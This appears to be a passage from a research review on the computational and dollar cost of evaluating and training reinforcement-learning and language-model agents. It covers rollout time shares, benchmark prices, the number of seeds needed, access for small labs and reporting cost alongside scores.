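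However, fast environments let researchers catch mistakes that they would probably miss in slow ones. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid task, an agent with memory beat one without by 25 points, which seemed to show a clear benefit of memory. Another 128 runs, which took about 24 hours on the laptop, suggested a different explanation. A memory-free agent of the same size scored within 3.3 points of the agent with memory once it could see how much time had passed in the episode. Few laboratories could do so many control runs if each one took days.

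Jordan and colleagues argue for more experiments of this kind. Because reliable rankings take so much computation, they want researchers to use small controlled experiments to learn why an algorithm works and large benchmarks to check that it still works at scale. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from a major conference in 2022, 91% compared performance and only 35% included an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works. Their advice suits transfer well, because a few targeted experiments might explain why layers from a River Raid agent failed to help on River Raid, while a larger ranking would not.

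### The price of testing language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has to generate text at every step, and often has to operate a browser or run a program too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in areas such as programming and web navigation. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or nearly $2 each. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000. As Ndzomga points out, the $40,000 covered only one run of each configuration, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary across repeated runs.

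*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives newer prices, taken from a public leaderboard in June 2026. Each figure in the table is the cost of one pass through a benchmark.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | Commit0 (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $715 | $2,270 | $1,305 | $674 |
| GPT-5.5 | $760 | $1,453 | $122 | $300 |
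| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $935 | $641 | $297 | $64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on SWE-bench Multimodal, so organisers cannot use an entry's cost on one benchmark to predict its cost on another. Running each model five times on SWE-bench Verified alone would cost about $12,000 in total.

*EarlyEval* shortens evaluation by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues trained a program on other agents' past runs to predict success or failure from the steps so far. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and eliminated 26% of the steps. Agents' scores shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking barely changed. An error of that size is acceptable for routine testing, but it would matter if the gain from transfer were only two points. The predictions might also be wrong for an agent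 that had learned an unusual approach on earlier tasks, because the program was trained on the behaviour of others.

### Rollouts in language-model training

Measuring transfer with an adaptation budget requires training the agent as well as testing it, and rollouts often take up most of the training time. Published measurements vary widely:

- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% of training time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.
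- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65% to 72%.
- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found 49% to 58% in its own smaller tests.

The share of training time spent on generation depends on the size of the model, the length of its answers and how the system schedules the work. Long answers slow training most when it has to wait for the slowest one in each batch. In *History Rhymes*, the first processor to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Faster generation shortens only part of each training step. The technique in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* generated text up to 1.77 times as fast, which made the whole step 1.41 times as fast.

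*SortedRL* (2026) reports that the rollouts for one training step typically take 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a run of 500 steps would spend at least five days on rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between seeds in its language-model experiments. With that standard deviation, the formula above gives 16 seeds per method to demonstrate a gain of five points and about 99 for a gain of two. If both figures applied to the same system, comparing two methods to demonstrate a five-point gain from transfer would take 32 runs, or more than five months if they were done one after another. A two-point gain would take nearly three years. Running them in parallel on more machines would take less time but the same amount of computation.

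Agents that use software will probably need even more time. *SortedRL* predicts that rollouts will take up a growing share of training time as models interact with their surroundings over many turns. An agent repairing a program, for instance, has to wait for the tests to run after each change.

### Who can afford to take part

In Ndzomga's study, running one agent once on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks cost a median of about $800. Many university groups could pay that for a final result, but not for every change they try. Ndzomga warns that such costs are a barrier for independent researchers and small laboratories. A company that can afford 100 random seeds can establish smaller gains than a group that can afford only five. If reviewers required 100 seeds from everyone, the published evidence would improve, but fewer groups could afford to produce it.

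Sharing completed runs would reduce the computation each laboratory has to do. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) offers a public collection of tracked experiments, partly because some researchers lack the computing power to reproduce baselines. In transfer research, the saving would depend on the adaptation budget. In the ten-game example with full-length target training, shared source runs would save a laboratory only 50 of its 500 runs. If each target run used 10 million frames, they would save 10 billion of the 14.5 billion frames, or 69%. The collection would have to include the trained networks as well as the scores, and everyone would have to use the same version of each environment.

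### Reporting cost with the score

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that evaluations of agents must control for cost, and plots accuracy against price. Kapoor and colleagues adopted this approach for their leaderboard, which shows the most accurate models available at each level of spending. The most expensive model was among them on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

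Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Researchers should therefore record quantities that don't depend on prices, such as environment steps, tokens and processor-hours, and date any dollar figures. In transfer experiments, they should list these quantities separately for source training.

Organisers could also fix the total budget in advance. With 10 billion frames for each transfer method, including its source and scratch runs, a benchmark could cover ten games with five seeds and 20 million frames per run. This would test 90 ordered pairs but leave many of the individual results uncertain. The same budget could instead cover four games with 63 seeds and about 10 million frames per run, which would test only 12 pairs but with enough runs to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in each. Four games seem the better choice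 for a first common benchmark, because laboratories could check whether they get the same answers before adding more tasks.
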